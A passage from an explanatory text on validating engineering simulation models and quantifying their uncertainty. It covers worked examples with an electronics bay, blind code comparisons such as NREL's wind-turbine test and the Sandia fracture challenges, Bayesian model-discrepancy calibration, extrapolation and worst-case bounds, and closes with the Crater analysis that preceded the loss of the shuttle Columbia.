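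He also points out that matching curves indicate a good model when both describe real variation between bays, but not when both describe ignorance about one bay. For example, if the prediction and the measurement are both 78 °C, each with a standard uncertainty of 1.5 °C, the area between the curves is zero, but the true values could still differ by 3 or 4 °C. V&V 20 handles this case better because it reports a model error of 0 ± 4.2 °C.

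Small samples cause trouble for both methods. A single reading of exactly 78 °C, at the centre of the bay's predicted distribution, still gives an area of 1.2 °C, because the reading plots as one step and the prediction as a smooth curve. Romero adds that engineers who estimate the central 95 per cent of a population by fitting a normal distribution capture the true range only about 26 per cent of the time with eight samples and 28 per cent with 32. In his view, neither approach has been shown to adequately handle sparse data, which is what most engineers have.

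### A blind test of wind-turbine codes

Few comparisons have met the conditions for a validation experiment as fully as one that the US National Renewable Energy Laboratory (NREL) ran in 2000, reported in *NREL Unsteady Aerodynamics Experiment in the NASA-Ames Wind Tunnel* (Simms, Schreck and colleagues, 2001). NREL had tested a research turbine with a 10-metre rotor outdoors for more than ten years, but the wind changed too quickly for NREL to link a particular force on the blade to a particular flow. It therefore put the whole turbine into the world's largest wind tunnel, whose test section measures 24.4 by 36.6 metres.

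The tunnel's speed varied by no more than 0.25 per cent from its set value. Because the power in the wind rises with the cube of its speed, this changes the power by less than 1 per cent. NREL and NASA measured pressures with separate systems, which differed on average by less than 0.22 per cent of full scale, and NREL recalibrated its 155 pressure sensors on the blades every half-hour. Readings taken a week apart were almost identical. The team recorded more than 1,700 test conditions.

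NREL then invited specialists to predict 20 of the cases without seeing the data. Thirty experts from 18 organisations took part, using 19 modelling tools. All received the same detailed description of the turbine, including wind-tunnel measurements of lift and drag on the blade's cross-section. NREL deliberately let them choose which of those measurements to use and how to correct them for a rotating blade, as they would in ordinary work, so the spread in the results reflects differences between modellers as well as between codes. It also promised anonymity, since the participants were risking their reputations.

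The easiest case was a wind of 7 metres per second, blowing straight at the rotor, with no part of the blade stalled (a blade stalls when the air stops following its surface). Predictions of power ranged from 25 to 175 per cent of the measured value, and predictions of the force bending the blades from 85 to 150 per cent. At 20 metres per second, with most of the blade in stall, the power predictions ranged from 30 to 250 per cent, though the report's summary gives the upper figure for stalled conditions as 275. The measured values often fell near the average of all the predictions, which made it hard for the modellers to blame the experiment. A designer normally has only one code and one modeller, and so would not have had such an average to use.

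Measurements along the blade revealed more than the totals did. Some models put too much force on one part of the blade and too little on another, and the errors cancelled to give the right power or bending force. Simms and colleagues call this luck, and note that a designer who relied on such a model would build the wrong blade. One code predicted the torque on the shaft well but the bending badly. Because errors can cancel in the totals, another of Roy and Oberkampf's guidelines is that experimenters should measure local quantities as well.

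One code, which solved the equations of fluid flow in three dimensions, was consistently the best at predicting the forces along the blade, even in deep stall. But it took days of computer time for each case and could handle only the simplest ones, with the wind straight on. Its success also depended partly on which blade NREL had chosen, since its user said he had had poor results with some other blade shapes. A reader who saw only this code's results would have formed a very different idea of the state of the art.

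These figures describe the codes of 2000 and do not indicate how accurate today's codes are. They do show how overconfident experts can be, since the spread in the easy cases surprised the participants. The conditions were also easier than in real design work, because a modeller would know much less about a turbine that has not been built. NREL planned to tune the existing codes to the tunnel data in the near term, after which agreement with those data would no longer count as validation.

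### The Sandia Fracture Challenges

Sandia has run three blind comparisons on a different problem, how ductile metal tears. Sandia gives the teams measurements on simple specimens, and the teams use them to predict how a part with an unfamiliar shape will deform and break. This directly tests the step from lower to higher levels.

Thirteen teams entered the first challenge, using methods that ranged from very simple engineering calculations to elaborate simulations spanning several length scales. *The Sandia Fracture Challenge*, the paper on that round, reports a "striking lack of consistency" between the groups. The experimenters and the modellers worked independently and kept their results confidential.

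The third challenge used a more difficult part. *The Sandia Fracture Challenge*, a talk by Kramer, Boyce and colleagues on all three rounds, describes it as a 3D-printed stainless steel bar with holes through it and internal cavities that no conventional machine could have cut. Printed metal also tends to vary more than ordinary metal. To compensate, the teams received a great deal of data, including pulling tests on specimens printed on the same tray and maps of the metal's grain structure.

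*The third Sandia fracture challenge* (2019) reports that the teams generally predicted the deformation and failure of the whole bar better than teams in earlier rounds did. It takes this as a sign that the models had matured and that teams had adopted the best practices of previous rounds. That is plausible, but the shape, the material and the supplied data all changed between rounds, so some of the improvement may be due to the richer data. The wind-turbine results also call for caution about any score based on the behaviour of a whole part.

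Organisers continue to set such problems in other fields. In *The VT-NASA CFD Turbulence Model Validation Challenge*, a keynote at ASME's symposium in May, Roy (2026) presented one for turbulence models used in fluid-flow codes. A project with one design and one simulation, like the bay's, can borrow the essential part with almost no extra work by having the test engineer seal the thermometer readings until the analyst has signed and dated a prediction.

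## Estimating the error in the equations themselves

The bench test showed that the bay's model predicts a temperature 3 °C too low at 50 W, but the decision depends on the temperature at 60 W. To estimate the error at 60 W, the team has to decide what causes it, and many causes could explain a single thermometer reading. The National Research Council calls model inadequacy the most difficult part of VVUQ, and arguably the most important, because carefully accounting for every other uncertainty may be meaningless if the model is grossly wrong.

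### Two repairs that fit equally well

The simplest fix is to raise the resistance from 1.12 to 1.18 °C per watt. The model then gives 22 + 50 × 1.18 = 81 °C, which matches the reading exactly. The new value is only two standard uncertainties above the old one, so a reviewer would probably not question it.

Suppose that a small monitoring unit, which the model leaves out, runs at constant power beside the bay, both on the bench and in service. If the resistance really is 1.12 and the unit warms the bay by 3 °C, the temperature is 22 + 56 + 3 = 81 °C, which also matches exactly.

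| Power | Resistance raised to 1.18 | Resistance 1.12, plus 3 °C from the neighbouring unit | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 W | 81.0 °C | 81.0 °C | 0 |
| 60 W | 92.8 °C | 92.2 °C | 0.6 °C |
| 150 W | 199 °C | 193 °C | 6 °C |

At 60 W the choice hardly matters, since both answers are below 100 °C. The bay could not withstand 150 W, but that row shows how the gap between the answers grows with distance from the test. Neither a better thermometer nor a hundred repeats at 50 W would help the team choose, because both explanations predict the same result there.

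A good fit can hide model-form error in this way. If the neighbouring unit is the cause, the fitted resistance compensates for heat that the equation still leaves out.

A different test could distinguish the two explanations. With the bay's heaters off and the monitoring unit running, the first predicts 22 °C and the second 25 °C, a gap three times the thermometer's uncertainty. But the team would run this test only if someone already suspected the unit.

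### Model, discrepancy and noise

Kennedy and O'Hagan (2001), in *Bayesian Calibration of Computer Models*, proposed a way to fit a model while admitting that its equations are wrong. The usual practice was to calibrate a model and then make predictions with the fitted values. Kennedy and O'Hagan instead wrote each observation as the sum of three parts:

z = η(x, θ) + δ(x) + ε

Here z is the measurement, x stands for the experimental conditions (for the bay, the power), and η is the model's output with its parameters θ (for the bay, the resistance) at their best values. The discrepancy δ is reality minus the model's output at those values, and ε is measurement noise. The discrepancy has the opposite sign to ASME's model error, which is simulation minus truth, so a model that is 3 °C too cold has a discrepancy of +3 °C. The discrepancy also includes any mesh error the team has not removed,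 so a correction fitted on a coarse mesh may be wrong for a fine one.

Nobody knows the shape of δ in advance, so Kennedy and O'Hagan describe it with a Gaussian process, which engineers also use for surrogates. They then use the data to update beliefs about θ and δ together. The resulting predictions include the remaining uncertainty about the parameters and a correction for any model inadequacy evident in the data. Kennedy and O'Hagan illustrated the method with data from a release of radiation at Tomsk and from a simulated nuclear accident.

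A stripped-down version for the bay shows how the calculation treats the 3 °C gap. The uncertain resistance could shift the temperature at 50 W by 1.5 °C (one standard deviation), and the thermometer could be off by 1.0 °C. The team has to choose a standard deviation for the discrepancy. If all three are independent, normally distributed and centred on zero, Bayes' rule divides the gap among them in proportion to their variances:

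| Assumed standard deviation of the discrepancy | Put down to resistance | Put down to discrepancy | Put down to thermometer | Updated resistance (°C per watt) | Prediction at 60 W |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 °C | 2.1 °C | 0 | 0.9 °C | 1.162 | 91.7 °C |
| 1 °C | 1.6 °C | 0.7 °C | 0.7 °C | 1.152 | 91.8 °C |
| 3 °C | 0.6 °C | 2.2 °C | 0.2 °C | 1.131 | 92.1 °C |

The last column assumes that the discrepancy is the same at 60 W as at 50 W. The prediction changes by only 0.4 °C between the top and bottom rows, but the explanation for it changes completely. This is acceptable to an engineer who needs only the bay's temperature near 50 W, but not to one who plans to reuse the fitted resistance in another product, because the resistance depends mostly on a number the team chose before seeing the data.

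### Why more data do not settle it

O'Hagan (2015), in *Inverting an Imperfect Model*, explains why more data do not solve this problem. Suppose the team had unlimited readings and knew the real temperature exactly at every power it had tested. It could still choose any resistance and define the discrepancy as the real temperature minus the model's prediction, and the sum of prediction and discrepancy would match reality. For example, a resistance of 0.9 gives 67 °C at 50 W and needs a discrepancy of 14 °C. The data determine the sum, but not how to divide it between model and discrepancy. Statisticians call this non-identifiability.

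Only prior knowledge can separate the model's output from the discrepancy, the error in its equations. *General Bayesian L2 calibration of mathematical models* (2021) points out that in Kennedy and O'Hagan's method, the parameter value being estimated depends on the covariance function, which expresses how smooth and how large the analyst expects the discrepancy to be. Two analysts with the same data and model could therefore be estimating different values. In *Bayesian Calibration of Inexact Computer Models*, Plumlee (2017) objects that the usual method leaves the parameter undefined and gives too broad a range for it.

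One response is to define the parameter as the value that minimizes the squared difference between the model and reality. This gives a definite target, but the best-fitting value in a wrong model need not be the true physical value. The National Research Council advises engineers to treat fitted parameters as tuning parameters unless they can safely assume that the discrepancy is zero. On that view, the bay's 1.18 is a setting that makes the model work near 50 W, and engineers should not list it as a material property.

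### The simple machine

Brynjarsdottir and O'Hagan (2014) studied the problem with a simple example. A machine turns effort x into work y, and the model is y = βx. The parameter β is the machine's efficiency without friction, and its true value is 0.65. The real machine loses some work to friction, so it follows y = 0.65x / (1 + 0.05x). At an effort of 4, the real output is 2.17, while the model with β = 0.65 gives 2.60.

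O'Hagan's slides show what happens when an analyst ignores friction and fits the straight line. The table gives the estimates of β for different amounts of data, with standard deviations in brackets:

| Observations | Effort from 0.1 to 2 | Effort from 0.1 to 4 | Effort from 2 to 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0.549 (0.063) | 0.562 (0.029) | 0.533 (0.023) |
| 31 | 0.656 (0.038) | 0.570 (0.017) | 0.529 (0.011) |
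| 91 | 0.611 (0.021) | 0.571 (0.012) | 0.528 (0.007) |
| Unlimited | 0.605 | 0.565 | 0.529 |

With efforts up to 4, the true value lies about 3 standard deviations from the estimate after 11 observations and more than 6 after 91, so the extra data make the analyst more certain of a wrong answer. One entry, 0.656, is close to the true value only because of random noise, and more observations over the same range move the estimate away from the true value. The estimate also depends on which efforts the analyst measures at, because friction matters more at high effort.

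A model can match the output well even when its parameter estimates are inaccurate. O'Hagan's second example is an object that heats up in a hot medium and then cools as the medium cools. With 91 observations over the longest time range, the fitted model gives a peak temperature of 11.85 when the real one is 12.17, an error of under 3 per cent. But the fitted initial heating rate is 12.77 instead of 10, an error of 28 per cent.

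Adding a discrepancy term to the model of the simple machine makes the range for β much wider, and more data no longer make the estimate worse. But the range still excludes the true value, 0.65. Predictions of the work done at an effort of 1.5, within the observed efforts, are good and improve with more observations. To recover β, Brynjarsdottir and O'Hagan had to add information about friction. They required the discrepancy to be zero and flat at zero effort, and to be falling at efforts of 0.5 and 1.5.

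Those conditions are sensible for a machine with friction, but few engineers know as much about what their model leaves out. A re-analysis in *Physical Parameter Calibration* (2022) recovers the true efficiency of exactly 0.65 if the analyst assumes that the discrepancy, added up over efforts from 0.2 to 4, comes to −0.6035. That number is the true total loss, given by the area between the ideal line and the real curve.

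A discrepancy term can work better than it did here. *Bayesian Calibration of Imperfect Computer Models using Physics-Informed Priors* (2022) fits a simplified model of blood flow in arteries to data generated by a fuller one. Without a discrepancy term, the fitted resistance becomes more biased as the missing effect grows, and the estimated measurement noise is too high because it includes error from the missing physics. With the term, the estimated ranges cover the true values. This check was possible because the data were simulated, so an engineer with a real bay could not make it.

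### Correcting the output

*Implicit and explicit treatments of model error in numerical simulation* (Smyl, 2025) divides methods for handling model error into two groups. Explicit methods add a term that represents the error. Implicit methods leave the model unchanged and widen the uncertainty to allow for the error. Kennedy and O'Hagan's discrepancy term is explicit and corrects the model's output.

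An engineer can apply an output correction to a commercial simulation program without access to its source code. The correction works well between tested conditions, and its shape shows where the model is weakest. In a National Research Council example, a model with gravity but no air resistance predicts the fall of a bowling ball well but does poorly for a basketball and a baseball. Adding a correction proportional to the height of the drop, with a factor that depends on the ball's size and density, greatly improves the predictions. The council still trusts them less than predictions from a model with air resistance, because the correction does not come from physics.

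An output correction misleads mainly because it repairs only the output it was fitted to. Adding 3 °C to the bay's average temperature gives the team no information about the hottest chip. The model's other results, such as the heat leaving each surface, remain those of a bay at 78 °C. Far from the data, a Gaussian process correction fades to zero, so the prediction returns to that of the uncorrected model.

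*Uncertainty quantification in mechanics* (2026) recommends adding a correction when the differences that remain after calibration form a smooth pattern. Suppose the neighbouring unit is the real cause and the team measures the bay at 20, 30, 40 and 50 W. The best-fitting resistance is 1.198, and the measured temperatures differ from the model's by +1.4, +0.7, −0.1 and −0.9 °C. Random errors would rarely fall so steadily as power rises. A single test at 50 W could not show such a pattern.

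One of Smyl's implicit methods suits teams that have both a fast model and a slow, detailed one. The team runs both on a set of cases and calculates the average and spread of the differences. It then uses the fast model, adding the average to its output and treating the spread as extra measurement noise. This has worked well in medical imaging, where it lets engineers use coarse meshes without biasing the image. Smyl warns that the differences may not follow a normal distribution. A more basic limit is that the method misses any error the two models share, because it only measures the difference between them.

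### Correcting the equations from inside

Engineers can instead put the correction in the part of the equations they trust least. In the bay's model, the team has no reason to doubt that the heat flowing out equals the heat coming in. It does have reason to doubt its list of heat sources. Adding an unknown source Q gives

P + Q = (T − T_s) / R

With R at 1.12, Q must be 3 / 1.12 = 2.7 watts to match the bench reading. Every temperature in the detailed model then changes consistently, and the heat still balances. Someone can also check the corrected value of Q with a power meter on the monitoring unit.

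Smyl describes a combustion study by Sargsyan and colleagues that follows the same principle. Some of the reaction pathways were not well known, so they added correction terms to the reaction equations and fitted them together with the physical parameters. The National Research Council regards the air resistance term in a falling-ball model as a correction of this kind, and says that corrections with a stronger physical basis should hold over a wider range of conditions.

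This approach can mislead because the modeller decides where in the equations the error goes. If the resistance is really 1.18 and the monitoring unit gives off no heat, the fit will still attribute 2.7 watts to the unit, and the equation will seem better justified physically than it is. The committee warns that embedded corrections are confounded with parameters, just as other corrections are. They also require access to the code's equations, which a user of commercial software may not have.

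### Running rival models side by side

A team that cannot decide between explanations can keep several. The bay's team already has two, and the earlier doubt about constant resistance suggests a third. If the bay loses heat mainly to air that rises on its own, the heat loss grows roughly as the temperature difference to the power 1.25. Fitted to the same reading, this model gives a rise of 59 × 1.2^0.8 = 68.3 °C at 60 W:

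| Model, fitted to 81 °C at 50 W | Temperature at 60 W |
|---|---|
| Higher resistance | 92.8 °C |
| Heat from the neighbouring unit | 92.2 °C |
| Heat loss that grows faster than the temperature difference | 90.3 °C |

Running competing models shows how much the answer depends on assumptions that can't be tested against the data, and no one has to choose a single model too early. Averaging the models' predictions may also help, as it often would have in the wind-turbine test.

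But rival models may share an error, in which case their agreement is weak evidence that they are accurate. A team that ran only the first two models would report a narrow range, 92.2 to 92.8 °C. If the third model is right, the true temperature lies outside that range. The first two agree because both assume that heat flow is proportional to the temperature difference. Here the shared error is on the safe side, but the team could not have known that from the two models alone. Adding more models with the same assumption would make the agreement look stronger but no more reliable.

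The range of predictions from rival models is not a probability distribution, because the models are not a random sample of all possible models. The National Research Council treats it as an open research question whether a collection of models can be used to measure the gap between prediction and reality.

Groups that use the same data can still reach very different estimates if they choose different codes and methods. Wu, Xie and colleagues (2021), in *A Comprehensive Survey of Inverse Uncertainty Quantification of Physical Model Parameters*, describe a benchmark on reflooding, the stage of a reactor accident in which water refills the core. Sixteen institutions in eleven countries used data from a German test facility to estimate the uncertainty in their codes' physical models. Their results were widely dispersed, which no group could have seen from its own estimate alone. The survey attributes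 the spread mainly to the lack of an agreed procedure.

### Adding a safety factor

The oldest approach is to make the answer deliberately pessimistic. Nuclear engineers used to give their codes extreme inputs and unphysical assumptions, so that the codes overpredicted dangerous quantities such as the peak temperature of the fuel's metal casing. Wu and colleagues say that this assured safety but made the simulations considerably inaccurate and nuclear power less economical. From the late 1980s, US regulators let engineers instead make the most realistic prediction they could and add a quantified uncertainty.

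Unlike the alternatives, a safety factor does not require anyone to identify the error. It can cover the effect of a neighbouring unit that nobody noticed, provided the effect is small enough. It is also easy to apply and audit.

The difficulty is choosing the size of the factor. The bay's computed temperature rise at 60 W is 67.2 °C. Multiplying that rise by 1.1 gives a temperature of 95.9 °C, and the bay passes, but multiplying it by 1.2 gives 102.6 °C, and the bay fails. A factor chosen out of habit can therefore determine whether the bay is built. Pessimistic assumptions can also compound. The National Research Council describes a hypothetical system of 15 components, each with a failure probability between 0.002 and 0.007. The system's failure probability is 0.03 if every component has its best value and 0.10 if every component has its worst, which may be too wide a range to act on.

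Smyl would like safety factors to draw on measured discrepancies instead of rules of thumb, and the bay's team can do this. At the unfavourable end of the interval from the bench test, the model is 6.6 °C too cold at 50 W, so the true rise would be 62.6 °C instead of 56 °C, a ratio of 1.12. Applying that factor at 60 W gives 97.1 °C, which leaves a margin of 2.9 °C. The interval already includes the uncertain resistance, so a separate allowance for it would be the double counting that Romero warned about. The factor assumes that the error grows in proportion to the power, as it does if the model's resistance is too low. If the error is a constant 6.6 °C, as heat from a neighbouring unit would make it, the predicted temperature is 95.8 °C.

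## Using a model outside the conditions it was tested in

The bay's team estimated 97.1 °C at 60 W using a safety factor and 95.8 °C assuming a constant error of 6.6 °C. The estimates differ because the team has a measurement at 50 W but none at 60 W, so it has to assume how the model's error changes between the two. This is extrapolation, the use of a model outside its domain of validation. Most decisions that rely on a simulation involve some extrapolation, because people seldom simulate what they have already measured.

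### Three ways to leave the tested conditions

Going from 50 W to 60 W is extrapolation to a new input value, while the bay, the equation and the thermometer stay the same. Engineers often guard against this by checking that each input lies within the range they have tested, but they also need to check the combination of inputs. Suppose the team had tested the bay at 20 W in surroundings at 40 °C, and at 60 W in surroundings at 10 °C. Running it at 60 W in surroundings at 40 °C would be within both ranges, yet the model gives 107 °C for that case and less than 78 °C for either test.

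Extrapolation to an output that nobody has measured is harder to notice. The bench thermometer measures the bay's temperature, but the customer may need the temperature of one chip. Suppose the chip gives off 5 W through a joint with a resistance of 2 °C per watt, so the model predicts that the chip is 10 °C hotter than the bay. If the real joint has a resistance of 3 °C per watt, the chip is 5 °C hotter than predicted. The total heat leaving the bay is the same, so the bench thermometer gives the same reading, and repeating the measurement would not reveal the error.

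A model can be extrapolating to a system with new physics or new parts even when every input matches the tested conditions. Suppose the bay is put in a cabinet with the air at 22 °C and the power at 50 W, as on the bench. If moving air carried half of the heat on the bench, and the cabinet door halves the air's ability to carry heat, the thermal resistance rises from 1.12 to 1.49 °C per watt. The bay then runs about 19 °C hotter than the model predicts. A new policy can cause a similar change by altering how people behave.

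Users of large codes may not notice any of this. Nuclear safety codes rely on fitted formulas for the exchange of heat, mass and momentum between water and steam. Wu and colleagues explain that developers establish each formula's accuracy in a particular experiment, but the user no longer knows how accurate it is once it is inside a full reactor code and the conditions differ. The organisers of the reflooding benchmark with the widely dispersed results tried to check this directly. Participants estimated uncertainties from the German tests, and the organisers then used data from a second facility, in France, as a blind test of whether those uncertainties covered the results there.

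### The bay's total at 60 W

The bay's team can now add up everything that might make the temperature higher than the computed value. The last row but one is the unfavourable end of the interval from the bench test, where the model was up to 6.6 °C too cold. The table shows it first as a constant and then growing in proportion to power:

| Contribution at 60 W | Error stays constant | Error grows with power |
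|---|---|---|
| Computed temperature | 89.2 °C | 89.2 °C |
| Uncertain inputs (two standard uncertainties) | 3.6 °C | 3.6 °C |
| Numerical error | 0.5 °C | 0.5 °C |
| Error in the equations | 6.6 °C | 8.0 °C |
| Total | 99.9 °C | 101.3 °C |

The computed margin to the 100 °C limit was 10.8 °C, but the bay passes by 0.1 °C under one assumption and fails by 1.3 °C under the other.

Data at 50 W cannot show which assumption is right, because both give the same error there. Better data at 50 W could still help by making that error smaller. With the better thermometer and the measured casing described earlier, the model was at most 5.0 °C too cold. If production bays still vary by 3.6 °C, the totals become 98.3 and 99.3 °C, and the bay passes under either assumption.

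A reading at another power would be more informative. At 25 W, the model would be 3 °C too cold if its error is constant and 1.5 °C too cold if the error is proportional to power. The thermometer's uncertainty is 1 °C, so the team would need several careful readings to tell these apart. If the bench heaters can reach 60 W, testing the bay at that power is simpler. That removes the extrapolation in power and leaves only the difference between the bench and the customer's site, which neither total includes.

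The sum is also cautious because it includes the uncertain resistance twice, once in the 3.6 °C and again in the 6.6 °C. If the bay in service were the prototype, the team could leave out the 3.6 °C, as it did to get 95.8 and 97.1 °C. Production bays differ from the prototype, so both uncertainties apply, but they are unlikely to be at their worst together. Combining them as independent errors gives about 98 °C if the error is constant and 99 °C if it grows with power, and both values pass.

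The team's criterion required the upper end of the 95 per cent range to be below 100 °C, but it did not say how to combine the uncertainties. An engineer can therefore quote 98 °C to support approving the bay or 101.3 °C to question the design. The decision-maker needs to see both figures and the assumptions behind them. The error could also grow more than proportionally with power.

### When an extrapolation is defensible

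In *Validating Predictions of Unobserved Quantities*, Oliver, Terejanu and colleagues (2014) ask what justifies a prediction outside the conditions a model was tested in. They say that agreement with data is not enough, because it shows only that the model can predict what people have already observed. Their answer depends on the structure of physical models, most of which combine a well-established theory, such as the conservation of energy, with less reliable embedded parts, such as a formula for friction or heat loss.

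In symbols, let u be the state of the system, r the conditions it is in, and τ the quantity that the trusted theory needs but does not supply. Then

F(u, τ; r) = 0

τ ≈ τ_m(u; s, θ) + ε_m

F is the trusted theory, τ_m is the doubtful formula with fitted parameters θ, and ε_m is a statistical description of the formula's error. The symbol s stands for the conditions the formula depends on, which may be fewer than those the system depends on. For the bay, F is the requirement that heat flowing out equals heat coming in, and τ is the heat lost through the casing.

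Both the measured output and the quantity of interest depend on τ, so measurements of the output can provide evidence about the error in the quantity of interest. An output correction such as Kennedy and O'Hagan's does not provide this evidence, because there are no data for fitting a second correction to the unmeasured quantity.

The method of Oliver and colleagues is sound only under these conditions:

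- The trusted theory holds in the new conditions beyond reasonable doubt.
- Each doubtful formula stays within the range in which engineers have calibrated and tested it.
- The model, with its stated uncertainty, can plausibly account for all the available data, including the calibration data.
- The tests were sensitive to whatever the prediction is sensitive to. If the prediction depends strongly on a parameter that no test has constrained, it is only as good as the original guess at that parameter.

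The second condition allows the whole system to go beyond its tests while the doubtful part stays within them. In a building with a new shape and new loads, the formula for how the material stretches depends only on local conditions such as strain and temperature, so the engineer can check in the solution that these stay within the tested range. Similarly, the bay's designers might want a 100 W version with twice the casing area, which halves the resistance to 0.56 °C per watt. The power is double anything they have tested, but the temperature rise is 56 °C, the same as the model gives for the bench test. The heat-loss formula is therefore still being used within its tested conditions, unless air moves differently around a larger box. The original bay at 60 W has a rise of 67 °C, which is outside the tested range even though the change in power is much smaller.

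Oliver and colleagues demonstrate the method on a weight attached to a spring and a damper, a device that resists motion as a car's shock absorber does. Newton's second law is the trusted theory. The doubtful parts are the assumptions that the spring's pull is proportional to displacement and the damper's resistance is proportional to speed:

m ẍ + c ẋ + k x = 0

where m is the mass, x its position, k the stiffness of the spring and c the strength of the damper. The modeller has measured positions for masses of 1 and 2, and has to predict the top speed of a mass of 5. This is an extrapolation both to a new input value and to an output nobody has measured. The "real" system is itself a simulation, in which the damper's fluid warms up as it works and c changes with the temperature. The modeller's equation leaves this out.

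A modeller who trusts the equation fits k and c to the data for a mass of 1 and gets a k of 2.95, close to the true value of 3. The errors in position are small, but the measurements are very precise. For several of them, the probability under the fitted model of a result at least as unlikely is about one in a million or less. The model therefore fails on the data used to calibrate it. Oliver and colleagues reject it for extrapolation because the cause of the errors is unknown, so nobody can say how they will behave at a mass of 5.

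Suppose instead that the modeller knows the damper formula is wrong but not why. The modeller can easily let the damping coefficient c vary at random and widen the predictions until they cover the data. Oliver and colleagues would still not extrapolate from this model, however well it fits.

A modeller who has also noticed that the damper gets warm can use this to predict how c will vary with a heavier mass. The damper should take energy out more slowly, so it should warm less and c should vary less. If so, using the variation seen with a light mass should overstate the uncertainty for a heavy one. The modeller tests this by fitting the data for the mass of 2 separately, and the standard deviation of c falls from 0.041 to 0.023, as expected. The modeller then predicts the top speed for a mass of 5 using the larger standard deviation, and the true value is well within the predicted range.

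The last two modellers have the same data and the same statistical model, and seem to differ only in that one noticed the warm damper. This explains why more curve-fitting is a poor substitute for finding the cause of an error. The bay's team is like the modeller who knows that something is wrong but not what. A power meter on the monitoring unit would help the team find the cause. If the unit's heat accounted for the 3 °C error, the team would have a reason to expect the error to stay constant.

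The example is also a favourable one, because its inventors knew which effect they had left out. A comparison between masses of 1 and 2 gives only modest support for a prediction at a mass of 5. Oliver and colleagues acknowledge that even careful use of the procedure cannot detect an unrecognised effect that influences the prediction but not the tests.

### Bounding the worst case instead of predicting

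The bay's team could also stop trying to predict how the error behaves and ask how bad things could be, given what it knows. Owhadi, Sullivan and colleagues (2018), in *Optimal Uncertainty Quantification*, turn this into a calculation. They start from a requirement that the probability of failure must not exceed some value ε. They then consider every scenario consistent with the available information, where a scenario is a possible response of the system together with a possible distribution of its inputs. The lowest and highest failure probabilities among these scenarios give three possible outcomes:

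| Result | Conclusion |
|---|---|
| The highest probability is no more than ε | The system is safe even in the worst case |
| The lowest probability is more than ε | The system is unsafe even in the best case |
| ε lies between the two | The information is not enough to decide |

For one simple state of knowledge there is a formula. Suppose that all the team knows is that production bays average 92 °C and that the hottest and coolest differ by at most 20 °C. The largest possible share of bays at or above 100 °C is

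1 − (100 − 92) / 20 = 60 per cent

This figure comes from a scenario in which 60 per cent of bays are at exactly 100 °C and the rest are at 80 °C. Nobody expects a factory to produce such bays, but nothing the team knows rules them out. If the team could show that the spread is at most 10 °C, the bound would fall to 20 per cent, and at 8 °C it would reach zero. The team can therefore use the calculation to decide what is worth measuring.

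Owhadi and colleagues work through a larger example, in which a steel ball 1.8 mm across hits a steel plate at more than 2 kilometres per second. Failure here means that the ball does not go through. The plate's thickness, the speed and the angle of impact all vary within known ranges, and the average size of the hole is known roughly. The bound on the probability of failure depends on what else is known:

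| What is known | Highest possible probability of failure |
|---|---|
| Only how much each input can change the size of the hole | 43.7% |
| The formula for the size of the hole | 37.9% |
| The formula, and the median speed | 30.0% |
| The formula, and the exact distribution of every input | 3.8% |

In the last row the inputs are spread evenly over their ranges, and the actual probability is 3.8 per cent. The gap between 37.9 and 3.8 per cent comes from missing information, so a better calculation would not close it. A standard inequality applied to the information in the first row gives 66.4 per cent, a correct but unnecessarily loose bound.

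In the worst case, which gives the 37.9 per cent bound, 62 per cent of the plates have the minimum thickness, 38 per cent have the maximum, and every ball travels at the speed that just fails to pierce the thickest plate. Better control of the thickness would probably lower this bound, but better control of the angle would not.

This approach suits extrapolation because it allows the answer "cannot decide". If the bay's team allows for both a constant error and a growing one, its cautious totals run from 99.9 to 101.3 °C, and it cannot reach a verdict. The team then knows it needs another measurement.

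The guarantee holds only if the truth is among the scenarios considered. Owhadi and colleagues warn that physical laws may have been extended outside their range of validity, or that expert opinion may be wrong. If the team wrongly assumes that the error grows no faster than the power, the true outcome may be worse than the calculated worst case. The method makes the assumption explicit but cannot test it. The bounds can also be so wide that a project runs out of money before it gets an answer.

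### Crater and the loss of Columbia

The space shuttle Columbia broke up on its return to Earth on 1 February 2003, killing its crew of seven. A piece of insulating foam had come off the external fuel tank during launch and hit the left wing. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board (2003) examined how NASA and its contractors had assessed the damage while the crew was in orbit. Spaceflight Now reproduces the board's account.

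Engineers spotted the strike on film the day after launch. Boeing analysts worked through the weekend and estimated the foam's size as either 20 by 20 by 2 inches or 20 by 16 by 6 inches. They put its speed at about 750 feet per second (230 metres per second) and the angle of impact at less than 20 degrees. The board later found these estimates remarkably accurate.

To estimate the damage, the analysts used Crater, a mathematical model that predicts how deeply debris will penetrate the heat-resistant tiles on the shuttle's underside. Its developers had calibrated it with tests in which foam, ice and metal hit tiles, and it was suitable for pieces of about 3 cubic inches. NASA normally used it to judge whether small debris, usually ice, would threaten the shuttle during launch, and nobody had used it for a mission in orbit before. The larger estimate of the foam's size was 1,920 cubic inches,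 640 times the volume of the test pieces. The board's own best estimate was 400 times that volume.

Crater predicted damage deeper than the full thickness of the tile. This would have exposed the aluminium structure to the heat of re-entry, which might have burned through it. The engineers discounted the result because Crater had overestimated penetration in the tests with small projectiles, so they regarded it as conservative. It also ignored the dense lower layer of each tile, which is much stronger than the outer layer. They therefore assumed that the foam had not penetrated the shuttle's skin.

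The argument about the dense layer is physical and might have been right, but the argument from the small tests is also an extrapolation. The tests showed that Crater overpredicted the damage from pieces of about 3 cubic inches, but not whether it would overpredict, or by how much, for a piece hundreds of times larger. The engineers had no tested basis for either trusting Crater's prediction or correcting it downwards, so they should have concluded that they did not know how much damage to expect.

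The foam had in fact hit the front edge of the wing, which is made of reinforced carbon-carbon panels, a different material from the tiles. The analysts had a similar formula for these panels, calibrated in 1984 with ice, which people then considered the only realistic threat. It predicted that ice would penetrate a panel at angles above 15 degrees. One of the possible paths in a separate analysis had the foam hitting the panels at 21 degrees. Because foam is less dense than ice, the engineers judged that it would not penetrate at angles up to 21 degrees. No test of foam on a panel supported this qualitative extrapolation from ice. Some engineers were uncomfortable with it, but nobody analyzed the panels further.

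The Columbia Accident Investigation Board arranged the missing test after the accident. Warwick reported for FlightGlobal that a piece of foam weighing 0.76 kg hit a panel from the shuttle Atlantis at 237 metres per second and punched a hole about 40 centimetres across. An earlier shot, in which only a corner of the block struck, had merely cracked a panel, so the damage depended on the foam's orientation, which the simple argument that foam is lighter than ice did not account for. The board also commissioned an independent model of foam impacts from Southwest Research Institute, described in a later volume of its report. The board concluded, in findings also available on Spaceflight Now, that NASA's tools, including Crater, were inadequate for assessing debris damage.

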